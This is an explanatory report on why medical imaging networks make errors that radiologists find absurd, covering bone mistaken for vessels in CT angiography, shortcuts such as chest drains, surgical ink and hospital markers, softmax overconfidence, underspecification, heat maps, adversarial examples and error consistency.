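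Wang and colleagues published their comparison of the two methods in October 2026. It covered 35 patients at a hospital in Chongqing who had arteriovenous fistulas of the head or neck, which are abnormal direct connections between an artery and a vein. Doctors had confirmed every fistula by catheter angiography, in which they inject contrast through a thin tube inside the vessels. The researchers processed each CT scan with both methods. Two radiologists, who did not know which method had produced an image, rated how clearly they could see the fistula, the artery feeding it and the vein draining it, giving each up to two points.

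| | Deep learning | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Median score for the three structures, out of 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Median image quality, out of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Patients with at least one structure visible | 34 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| Median score in 12 patients with a fistula at the cavernous sinus | 6 | 1.5 |
| Average processing time | 41 seconds | 102 seconds |

The cavernous sinus is a vein-filled space beside the sphenoid, and the internal carotid runs through it. The thresholds did worst here, as expected from the overlap in brightness, although 12 patients are too few for a firm conclusion. The difference between 34 and 31 patients could easily be due to chance.

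Both methods started from the same scans, so the overlap in Hounsfield values cannot fully explain the mistake. Shape and position can evidently separate much of the bone from the vessels, and a network can learn to use them. Neither method received manual correction, which might have improved the threshold results. A structure could get the lowest score either because leftover bone hid it or because the program deleted it, so the scores do not show which mistake was more common. Every patient had a fistula, so the study also cannot show whether leftover bone would lead a reader to report one that isn't there.

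Subtraction removes bone without having to recognise it. The hospital scans the patient before and after injecting contrast, and a computer subtracts the first scan from the second. Bone at 900 HU in both scans becomes 0, while an artery that rises from 40 to 370 HU keeps a value of 330. Shi and colleagues developed their aneurysm detector on 1,177 sets of scans with the bone subtracted this way. Across eight test groups, it averaged between 0.13 and 0.44 false positives per scan.

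Subtraction can also cause errors. Shi and colleagues report that their detector missed some aneurysms because of excessive subtraction near the artery to the eye, which branches off the carotid close to the skull base. It also missed some that were obvious to radiologists. Shi and colleagues couldn't explain these misses, but suspect differences in scanners or scanning methods. They analysed misses rather than false positives because a missed aneurysm can have serious consequences, so they did not establish whether leftover bone had caused any false alarms.

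### What aneurysm detectors mark by mistake

Some current detectors raise few false alarms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) described how a program from the Israeli company Aidoc performed on 3,856 CT angiography scans at Northwell Health, a US hospital system. The program found 84.6% of the aneurysms, while radiologists working without it found 71.8%. When the program reported an aneurysm, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the radiologists.

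The published percentages imply about 46 false alerts from the program and 11 from the radiologists. Even if bone had caused all 46, the program would have made this mistake in only about 1.2% of scans.

Software also raises false alarms on scans where bone is not bright. Magnetic resonance (MR) angiography can show flowing blood as bright and bone as dark, so it offers a partial test of how much the overlap in brightness matters. For *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* (2026), Kuwabara, Ikawa and colleagues ran two versions of a Japanese program on 404 such scans. The older version averaged 1.16 false positives per scan and the newer one 0.879, with almost the same sensitivity. The program marks at most four places per scan, which limits its false positives. Some of the researchers work for its developer, LPIXEL.

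Of the older version's false positives, 47.1% were on the internal carotid. Bone cannot be the main cause on these scans. Kuwabara and colleagues point to the artery's winding course, small widenings where branches leave it, and overlapping veins. The same features probably cause some of the errors on CT too.

Two neurosurgeons from outside the company also judged whether the false positives were worth a reader's attention, with only one of them judging each mark. In a sample of 78 scans, the newer version had produced 103 false positives. Of these, 73 were normal anatomy, and the neurosurgeons considered about half of those useful to check. They considered the other 35 or so, about a third of all the false positives, unnecessary. Another 28 were actual or suspected aneurysms, including kinds that the study had not set out to count. The share of unnecessary marks comes closer to a rate of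 nonsensical errors than a count of all false positives, but an unnecessary mark is not always absurd.

*Clinically Validated XAI for Calcified Plaque Segmentation in Coronary CT Angiography*, published in August 2026, reports more clearly implausible marks by software that outlines calcium deposits in the walls of the heart's arteries. The most common false positives were outside the coronary arteries. The researchers suggest that likely causes include fat, heart muscle and calcium in other structures. Mistaking calcium elsewhere in the chest for calcium in an artery is close to mistaking bone for a vessel. One of the two networks tested made fewer implausible marks, so the software's design affects how often they occur.

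Gokhale and Dhamne blame false aneurysm alerts on the networks' reliance on local brightness. A fork in a healthy vessel is as bright as an aneurysm, so they built a filter that judges shape. It takes a patch of the scan 30 mm across, keeps the voxels above a brightness threshold, and sweeps a plane through them in 128 directions. At 25 positions in each direction, it calculates the Euler characteristic of the part that the plane has passed:

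χ = separate pieces − tunnels + enclosed cavities

A classifier uses a smoothed version of the resulting 3,200 numbers to decide whether the patch contains an aneurysm. In a test on several kinds of patches, it mistook 2.4% of vessel forks for aneurysms, along with 12.2% of patches of ordinary background tissue, which were supposed to be easy to classify. Gokhale and Dhamne suggest that some of this tissue happened to have a dome-like outline.

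Replacing brightness with shape can therefore reduce an understandable mistake and still leave an absurd one. The filter also still depends on brightness, because a threshold determines which voxels form the shape. Bone touching an artery could be counted as part of the artery. The filter has not yet been tested on a complete scan or compared directly with the networks it is meant to improve.

*Patch-Wise Deep Learning Method for Intracranial Stenosis and Aneurysm Detection*, from January 2025, also tested a detector that classifies small patches. The detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 76.5%, so it raised a false alarm for almost one in four people without an aneurysm.

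Earlier detectors could produce many more false positives. The Wuhan program found 97.5% of aneurysms but averaged 13.8 false positives per scan, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model's sensitivity for aneurysms comes at a price* (2020). The false positives occurred in areas with bone, veins, forks and bends in vessels, and calcium deposits. Two Mayo Clinic specialists noted that sensitivity fell to the low 90s at a more manageable four or five false positives per scan, and they thought the program would then add little to what a reader could find unaided. False alerts can also sway the people reading the scans, as a later section discusses.

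HeadXNet marked at least one voxel as an aneurysm in about a third of the aneurysm-free scans. *A Systematic Review of Deep-Learning Methods for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Bizjak and Špiclin, 2023) found rates from 0.16 to 13.8 false positives per scan in 13 studies of CT angiography. It lists bone that looks as bright as the vessels as one difficulty of this kind of scan. Differences between the studies do not show how much bone contributes, because each program had its own threshold and mix of patients. For example, the detector trained on subtracted scans had far fewer false positives than the Wuhan program, but it also missed more aneurysms.

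### An aneurysm that specialists took for bone

Radiologists have confused bone and vessels too. In *Cerebral aneurysm exclusion by CT angiography based on subarachnoid hemorrhage pattern*, Kelliny, Maeder and colleagues (2011) reviewed 241 patients examined for a burst aneurysm at a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. Catheter angiography or surgery confirmed a burst aneurysm in 166 of them. The original readers of the CT angiography scans had missed six of these aneurysms.

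Two experienced neuroradiologists later re-examined the misses and false alarms without knowing the correct answers. Each found four of the six missed aneurysms, but neither found one that was 3 mm wide and lay against the skull. Like the original readers, they took it for part of the sphenoid. Kelliny and colleagues attribute the mistake to the similar density of contrast and bone. In a 3D reconstruction, the aneurysm appears continuous with the bone.

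These specialists had the whole scan, could adjust the display and knew the anatomy. Scrolling through the slices did not help them, because a small bulge on the side of an artery does not continue from slice to slice as the artery does. Software that marks bone as an aneurysm makes the opposite mistake for the same reason.

The Wuhan program missed an aneurysm of the same size near the skull base in a 54-year-old woman. Xi Long, one of the researchers, said in the Radiological Society of North America news article *AI Helps Detect Brain Aneurysms on CT Angiography* that the program can miss aneurysms close to structures of similar density, such as bone.

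A mark on the sphenoid beside the carotid can be just as understandable. A mark in the solid bone at the top of the skull is harder to understand. An aneurysm grows from the wall of an artery, so a bright spot with no artery beside it cannot be one. Radiologists apply this rule without thinking. A network that learns only from small blocks of bright and dark voxels lacks the rule unless it happens to learn it from its training examples.

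Developers can build part of the rule into the software. Both versions of the Japanese program first extract the blood vessels from the MR scan, then look for aneurysms only on those vessels. Other programs combine 2D and 3D views to reduce false positives, as a later section explains. The Japanese program still marked plenty of normal anatomy, but many of those marks were on widened or awkwardly shaped vessels that a neurosurgeon would also want to check. Extracting the vessels is harder on CT because the program has to separate them from bone. Experienced neuroradiologists have also failed to do this at the skull base.

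## How does training on labelled images lead to such mistakes?

Because training rewards whatever lowers the loss, a network can learn a medically meaningless rule in the same way as a sound one.

### Why a meaningless feature can win

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Someone reading the image looks for the edge of the lung, which may be a very thin line. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube passed through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain shows up as a long bright line, usually much easier to find than the edge of the lung.

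Suppose a developer trains a network on 2,000 X-rays with these invented counts:

| | Collapsed lung | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 800 | 20 |
| No drain visible | 200 | 980 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The rule "a drain means a collapsed lung" gives the right answer for 800 + 980 = 1,780 images, or 89%, but it misses all 200 patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain. Those patients need the software most, because a patient with a drain already has a doctor who knows about the problem.

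The loss formula strongly favours this rule. A network that gives every image a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns only to recognise drains, its best scores are 800/820 = 0.98 for images with a drain and 200/1,180 = 0.17 for the rest. The average loss then falls by more than half, to 0.32, before the network has used any information about the lung.

Reducing the remaining loss can still lead the network to detect the edge of the lung. Whether it does depends on how many untreated patients the training set contains and how visible the edge is. Developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks first trained on everyday photographs. On an X-ray 43 cm wide, each pixel then covers almost 2 mm. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) suspect that losing this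 detail makes networks rely more on irrelevant features.

### Shortcuts left by medical care

The drain problem occurs in real data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one, and 80% did.

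The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Collapsed lungs tested | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall figure of 0.87 hides the poor result for patients without drains. But the comparison doesn't prove that the drains caused the difference, because patients who need one may have larger collapses that are easier to detect.

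*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes a more direct test. Earlier research had found that networks detected collapsed lungs with different accuracy in men and women. The gap was statistically significant when the researchers kept the original proportion of images with drains, but not when they balanced the images by whether a drain was present. They concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. Some gap may have remained after balancing.

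Faulty labels can strengthen a shortcut. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the ChestX-ray14 labels came from radiology reports and were not checked against each image, and some X-rays taken after treatment are still labelled positive. If the lung has re-expanded by then, the drain may be the only visible feature that fits the label.

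A network can also learn from its labels to ignore disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a collection of bone and joint X-rays in which 92% of the images with fractures were labelled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with worn joints were. The radiologists who labelled them may have considered the wear unimportant. A network trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.76 for worn joints, compared with 0.98 for images showing metal hardware.

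Surgical ink provides clearer evidence of cause and effect. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma detector approved for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified skin images. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas without ink, photographed them again after adding it, and then cropped the ink out of the pictures. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

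| Images | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 | Melanomas found, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 |
| With the ink cropped out | 3 | 23 |

The moles were the same in each set, so differences between patients cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms. These errors are nonsensical because a dermatologist knows that a pen stroke is not a sign of cancer. Cropping also removed some of the surrounding skin, which may be why the AI did even better on the cropped images than on the originals without ink.

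How the network came to associate ink with cancer is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas. This is plausible, since doctors mark the moles that worry them, but ink could also have disturbed the scores because it was rare or absent in the training images. In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and Fink found that placing four kinds of scale bar over skin images reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, with the worst scale bar causing the network to flag every harmless mole.

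### Shortcuts that identify the source of an image

A network can also learn which hospital produced an image, which helps it predict the label if the disease is more common at one hospital than another. Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

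The researchers trained a network on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled result was higher because the network could gain accuracy by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores than NIH images. A simple rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the X-rays had an AUC of 0.861 on the same pooled set. On images from Indiana, where telling the two hospitals apart was no help, the network's AUC was 0.815.

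A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technologists place metal markers in the picture to show left and right, and these often differ between hospitals. Covering the markers would not have hidden the source, because the network could also identify it from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

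To test whether unequal disease rates encourage this shortcut, the researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Every dataset had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
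| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that did best on images from its own hospitals did worst in Indiana. A developer who tested only on those images would have chosen it. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. But the researchers varied only the disease rates, so the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut.

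Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. A network trained to tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards made no errors on 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network trained to detect it could use the department as a shortcut.

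Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays, taken mostly from journal figures and websites, and the NIH collection for patients without the disease. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

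The researchers tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on the Spanish images. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't help either, so the drop was not due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

They then edited the X-rays. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. They measured the effect in log odds, where p is the network's predicted probability of COVID-19:

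log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The new marker raised the log odds for the negative image by 13.85. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a probability of 0.01% into 99%. The log odds for the positive image fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. No radiologist would change a diagnosis because of a different letter in the corner. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. These results are for individual images, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

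Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from the same collection and poorly on images from elsewhere, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts because all the images came from one region. The Spanish patients without COVID-19 had all attended one hospital, while those with it had attended several, and the two sets of images dated from different periods.

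Careful curation may remove some of these differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or patient position.

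### Predicting beer from a knee

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans, a task that should have been impossible. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, both better than guessing but well short of perfect.

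An X-ray may contain traces of the machine and clinic that produced it, even though a knee does not show what someone eats or drinks. If people at one clinic drink more beer than people at another, those traces help predict whether a patient drinks beer. The X-rays may also reveal something about a patient's age, sex or build, which could be related to beer drinking. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

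Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* adds that the researchers tried to remove these cues, with little success. When they stopped a network from using one pattern, it learned another that it had ignored. The researchers also caution that a network that can learn a cue does not necessarily use it when trained for a different task. The experiment therefore shows how much irrelevant information an X-ray contains, but not how often medical products depend on it.

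### Evidence from newer models

The networks in most of these experiments were research models from 2020 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current products. But recent research suggests that the problem persists. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to certain network designs and that adding more data does not necessarily help. If the extra images have the same link between drains and collapsed lungs, they reinforce the shortcut.

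Developers now often adapt one large pre-trained model to several tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model can carry over to all of those tasks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that newer models can have good average accuracy and still fail badly on a particular finding. The paper's main result also held on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung, so the older collection's unreliable labels cannot fully explain it.

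Searching for these failures automatically is also difficult. One method groups images by the network's internal feature values and looks for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on images of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, so the method could have alerted the researchers to the problem. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to discard variation that does not help with the task, so their feature values may not separate images by the technical differences that cause the errors.

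### When none of the available answers is right

Some nonsensical errors occur even without a shortcut, because a network can produce only the outputs its developers gave it. If these are "pneumonia" and "normal", it will label an image of a knee as one or the other.

Such a network first calculates a raw score z for each output. The softmax formula then turns the scores into percentages:

p(pneumonia) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

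Here z₁ is the score for pneumonia, z₂ is the score for normal, and e is about 2.718. With scores of 4 and 1, the result is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 95% for pneumonia, which leaves 5% for normal. The two percentages add up to 100% whatever the image shows.

The network's confidence depends only on the difference between the raw scores, so it can be high even for an out-of-distribution input, which is an image unlike those the model was trained on. Suppose someone sends a knee X-ray to the pneumonia network by mistake and both raw scores are very low, at −6 and −9. The difference is still 3, so the network again reports pneumonia with 95% confidence.

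| Raw score for pneumonia | Raw score for normal | Reported pneumonia | Reported normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| −6 | −9 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Even a 50–50 result does not mean "this isn't a chest". A difficult chest X-ray can produce the same numbers.

The last row shows how an unusual image can also raise confidence. In a typical network, each raw score is a weighted sum of the final feature values plus a constant, so doubling the feature values roughly doubles the scores. Raising the scores from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2 increases the reported probability from 95% to 99.8%, although the image may contain no further evidence of pneumonia. A bright metal object with sharp edges could have a similar effect because edge filters can respond strongly to it.

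The hospital-identification network that Zech and colleagues built had three outputs, one for each hospital system. If it received an X-ray from a fourth system, softmax would still divide 100% of the probability among the original three.

Many detectors avoid part of this problem by scoring each disease separately:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the network scores each disease separately, every disease can get a low probability, which amounts to "none of these". But the network still cannot name a disease outside its list. If the software displays "normal" whenever all the scores are low, the user may think it has ruled out diseases that are not on the list. A strange object can also still get a high score for one of the listed diseases.

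Training does not correct these mistakes if none of the training images shows a knee. Developers can add an output for "other", but this helps only if the training examples resemble the images the software will receive later.

Out-of-distribution inputs can be less obvious than an image of a knee. A new scanner or a different exposure setting can change an image only slightly and still lower accuracy. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that alarms that measure how far an image is from the training data catch extreme cases but are less reliable for these small changes. A later section covers methods for rejecting unfamiliar images.

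### Why a good test score does not rule this out

Two networks can get the same test score by using different features. Researchers call this underspecification because the training data and test score do not fully determine which rule a network learns.

The invented collapsed-lung images show how this can happen. Network A uses only the drain. Network B uses the edge of the lung and is right 89% of the time, with or without a drain.

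| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all 2,000 images | 1,780 | 1,780 |
| Collapsed lungs found with a drain, out of 800 | 800 | 712 |
| Collapsed lungs found without a drain, out of 200 | 0 | 178 |
| Controls with a drain wrongly flagged, out of 20 | 20 | about 2 |

A tester can tell the two networks apart only by scoring patients with drains separately from those without. Both networks score about 89% overall, and would continue to do so on more test images of the same kind.

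Chance affects which network a developer gets. Training often starts from partly random numbers and presents the images in random order. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave said that because of this randomness, one set of published instructions can produce "a whole range of models". He and his colleagues therefore trained and audited hundreds of networks. The Dartmouth experiment also supports this point, because networks that could not use one cue learned to use others that predicted the answer too.

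Testing at another hospital would expose some shortcuts but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered from the front or the back, at both familiar and new hospitals. If sicker patients at both hospitals are more often X-rayed from the front, a network that relies on this can do well at both. But it will fail on a very sick patient X-rayed from the back, and neither hospital's average score will show this weakness.

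### What heat maps can establish

Researchers often look for shortcuts with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *RoentMod* explains that the colour usually represents a gradient, or how much the output would change if the brightness of a pixel changed slightly. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that compares each image with a set of reference images:

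importance of a pixel = average of (its brightness − its reference brightness) × gradient

They calculated the gradient at many blends of the image and a reference, then averaged the results. A pixel gets a high value if changing it from the reference brightness to its actual brightness contributes strongly to the output.

A heat map shows which parts of an image affect a network's prediction, but not what the network has detected there. Colour over the lungs could reflect pneumonia or the exposure settings of one hospital's machine, so a plausible-looking map doesn't prove that a prediction makes medical sense. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the Dartmouth networks' predictions about refried beans came with spurious heat maps.

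Editing the image is a stronger test. The COVID-19 heat maps often highlighted the left–right markers and the shoulders, and moving these features changed the output. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The generator altered the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also often changed the markers and the edges of the picture. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, which suggests the classifiers used some real signs of disease along with the shortcuts.

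Some claims about these networks still depend on heat maps alone, including the suggestion that the COVID-19 networks used the outline of the heart and the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. In the pneumonia study, the experiment with unequal disease rates shows that networks used information about which hospital an image came from, but the evidence that metal markers helped them recognise the hospital comes from heat maps. For surgical ink, the before-and-after photographs establish the effect, and the heat maps only add support.

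### Which causes fit the documented errors

The evidence is much weaker for most of the errors described in earlier sections, because their causes have to be inferred from the images and what is known about the training.

| Error | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated collapsed lung missed | Shortcut | Lower accuracy without drains |
| Harmless mole flagged because of ink | Shortcut, or unfamiliar ink | The same moles with and without ink |
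| COVID-19 score changed by a marker | Shortcut | Edited X-rays |
| Blood clot labelled as enlarged lymph nodes | No output for clots | The researchers' account of the training |
| Pelvis with Paget's disease called normal | No output for that disease | The makers' account of the training |
| Underexposed X-ray read as fluid | Out-of-distribution input | A consultant's review of the image |
| Pacemaker or implant marked as a nodule | Unfamiliar object and no output for it | Inference only |
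| Rib end or nipple marked as a nodule | Resemblance to a nodule, with too little training on the difference | Inference only |

Underspecification explains how software with any of these faults can pass its tests. It has no row in the table because it does not produce a particular recognizable sign.

The false alarm over the pacemaker could also come from a shortcut, if patients with cancer in the training images had more devices than the others. The marker on the image, like a heat map, shows where the score was high but not why. A researcher with access to the program could digitally remove the pacemaker and see whether the score fell, then paste it into X-rays of healthy patients. If the program marked it there too, the device alone would be enough to cause the false alarm. The researcher would also need to count how often pacemakers appeared with and without a nodule in the training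 images to tell whether the cause was a shortcut or unfamiliarity.

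## Do networks and radiologists fail on the same images?

People who say no radiologist would make a certain mistake often assume that radiologists and networks use different information in an image. Researchers can test that assumption by removing one kind of information from the image and checking whose answers get worse.

### Blurred mammograms

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this with breast X-rays. They used a filter that weakens fine detail and leaves broad shapes mostly intact. A computer can break an image down into waves of brightness, with long waves forming the broad shapes and short ones forming the detail. The filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

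M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

Here D is the wave's frequency in cycles per millimetre of breast, and D₀ sets how severe the blur is. A wave at frequency D₀ keeps 61% of its strength, and one at twice that frequency keeps 14%.

Ten radiologists read 720 screening examinations. Each radiologist saw each examination once, at one of nine levels of blur picked at random, the mildest of which was no blur at all. Five copies of a network, each trained from different random starting numbers, read every examination at every level. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the blur from everything else that influences an answer:

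probability of reporting cancer = σ(type of lesion + that breast + effect of the blur + habits of that reader)

The function σ converts a score into a probability, as in detectors that score each disease separately.

The results depended on the type of cancer. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at finding these, as expected when the sign of disease is a fine detail. Other cancers appear as soft-tissue lesions, such as masses or distortions of the surrounding tissue. Blurring these had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to tell cancer from other tissue. The networks had evidently relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. This difference would have disappeared if Makino and colleagues had pooled the two types of cancer.

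They also tested where in the images this detail was. In 120 of the examinations, seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas, up to three per image. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring only the marked areas did limited harm to the networks, while blurring everything outside them did about as much harm as blurring the whole image.

The networks did not need this detail. New networks trained on blurred images separated soft-tissue cancers from other tissue about as well as the originals did on sharp images. The original networks probably used the detail simply because it lowered the loss. The experiment does not identify the detail, which could have been a real change in breast tissue or a shortcut. The evidence is also limited, because the test set contained only 30 soft-tissue cancers.

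Radiologists can use fine detail too. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) ran roughly the reverse experiment with 34 radiologists, filtering out the broad shapes and keeping the detail. Some of the mammograms looked normal but came from women who developed cancer two to three years later. Two of the four filter settings improved the radiologists' performance on these early images. The other two reduced their performance overall, and the order of the settings doesn't explain the difference, so the finding needs repeating. But it suggests that radiologists can sense an abnormality in a breast before a lesion is visible.

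### Images altered to fool a network

Adversarial examples are more extreme evidence that networks use unfamiliar features. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misreads it. The usual method turns training around. Instead of adjusting the network's numbers to reduce the loss, an attacker keeps them fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase it:

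new brightness = old brightness + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the brightness of a pixel and ε is a very small step. The sign is +1 or −1, so every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever pushes the network further towards a wrong answer.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a very simple network multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have an average size of 0.025, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one step out of 256 shades of grey. The raw score can then rise by 50,176 × 0.004 × 0.025, or about 5. A rise from −2 to 3 increases the reported probability of disease from 12% to 95%.

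Someone has to calculate these changes, so adversarial examples are not among the mistakes that software makes on ordinary scans. But researchers disagree about what they show about networks in general. Some see them as evidence of a defect, in which the network responds to meaningless noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks respond to patterns that do predict the answer but that people cannot see.

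Their main experiment used everyday pictures. They altered each picture slightly so that a network put it in a different category, then changed its label to match. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps a network recognise real cats.

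In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepted that such patterns can predict the answer, but questioned whether that makes them real features of the object. Some could be artefacts of how the network processes the data. He pointed out that artefacts can still be useful to people who understand where they come from. Astronomers, for example, use the Doppler shift in a star's light to measure how fast the star is moving. On this view, researchers have to investigate each pattern before deciding whether to trust it.

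The psychologist Chaz Firestone raised a different objection in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A person may fail to respond to a pattern because the eye cannot resolve it, even if the brain could have used it. A fair comparison therefore requires giving people and networks similar limits. Makino and colleagues took some precautions of this kind. Earlier research had found that radiologists notice blur in a mammogram from about 0.4 mm, and the results held when the team left out the milder levels of blur.

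The dispute leaves open whether an invisible pattern that predicts cancer is a sign of disease that radiologists have not learned to see or a trace of the hospital's equipment. Either kind of pattern can make a network right where people are wrong, and can also lead to errors that people find bizarre.

### How to measure shared mistakes

A radiologist and a network can use different features and still make mistakes on the same images. For example, both may misread a badly exposed X-ray, even if the radiologist looks for the edge of the lung and the network responds to texture. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare their errors image by image.

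Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two readers, human or machine, fail on the same images beyond what chance would give. The calculation starts with the agreement expected by chance. If the first reader is right on a share p₁ of the images and the second on a share p₂, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share:

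c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, κ, compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the overlap is what chance would give, and 1 means the two readers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative value means they share fewer mistakes than chance would give.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 950 of 1,000 images and a program is right on 900. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If they are both right or both wrong on 880 images, error consistency is (0.88 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.14. These totals also determine how many mistakes they share:

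| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 865 | 85 | 950 |
| Radiologist wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The program and the radiologist share 15 mistakes, three times the five expected by chance, although error consistency is only 0.14. Even if the program had failed on every image that the radiologist got wrong, error consistency would be only 0.64, because the program makes twice as many mistakes. Low values therefore need careful interpretation when the two readers differ in accuracy.

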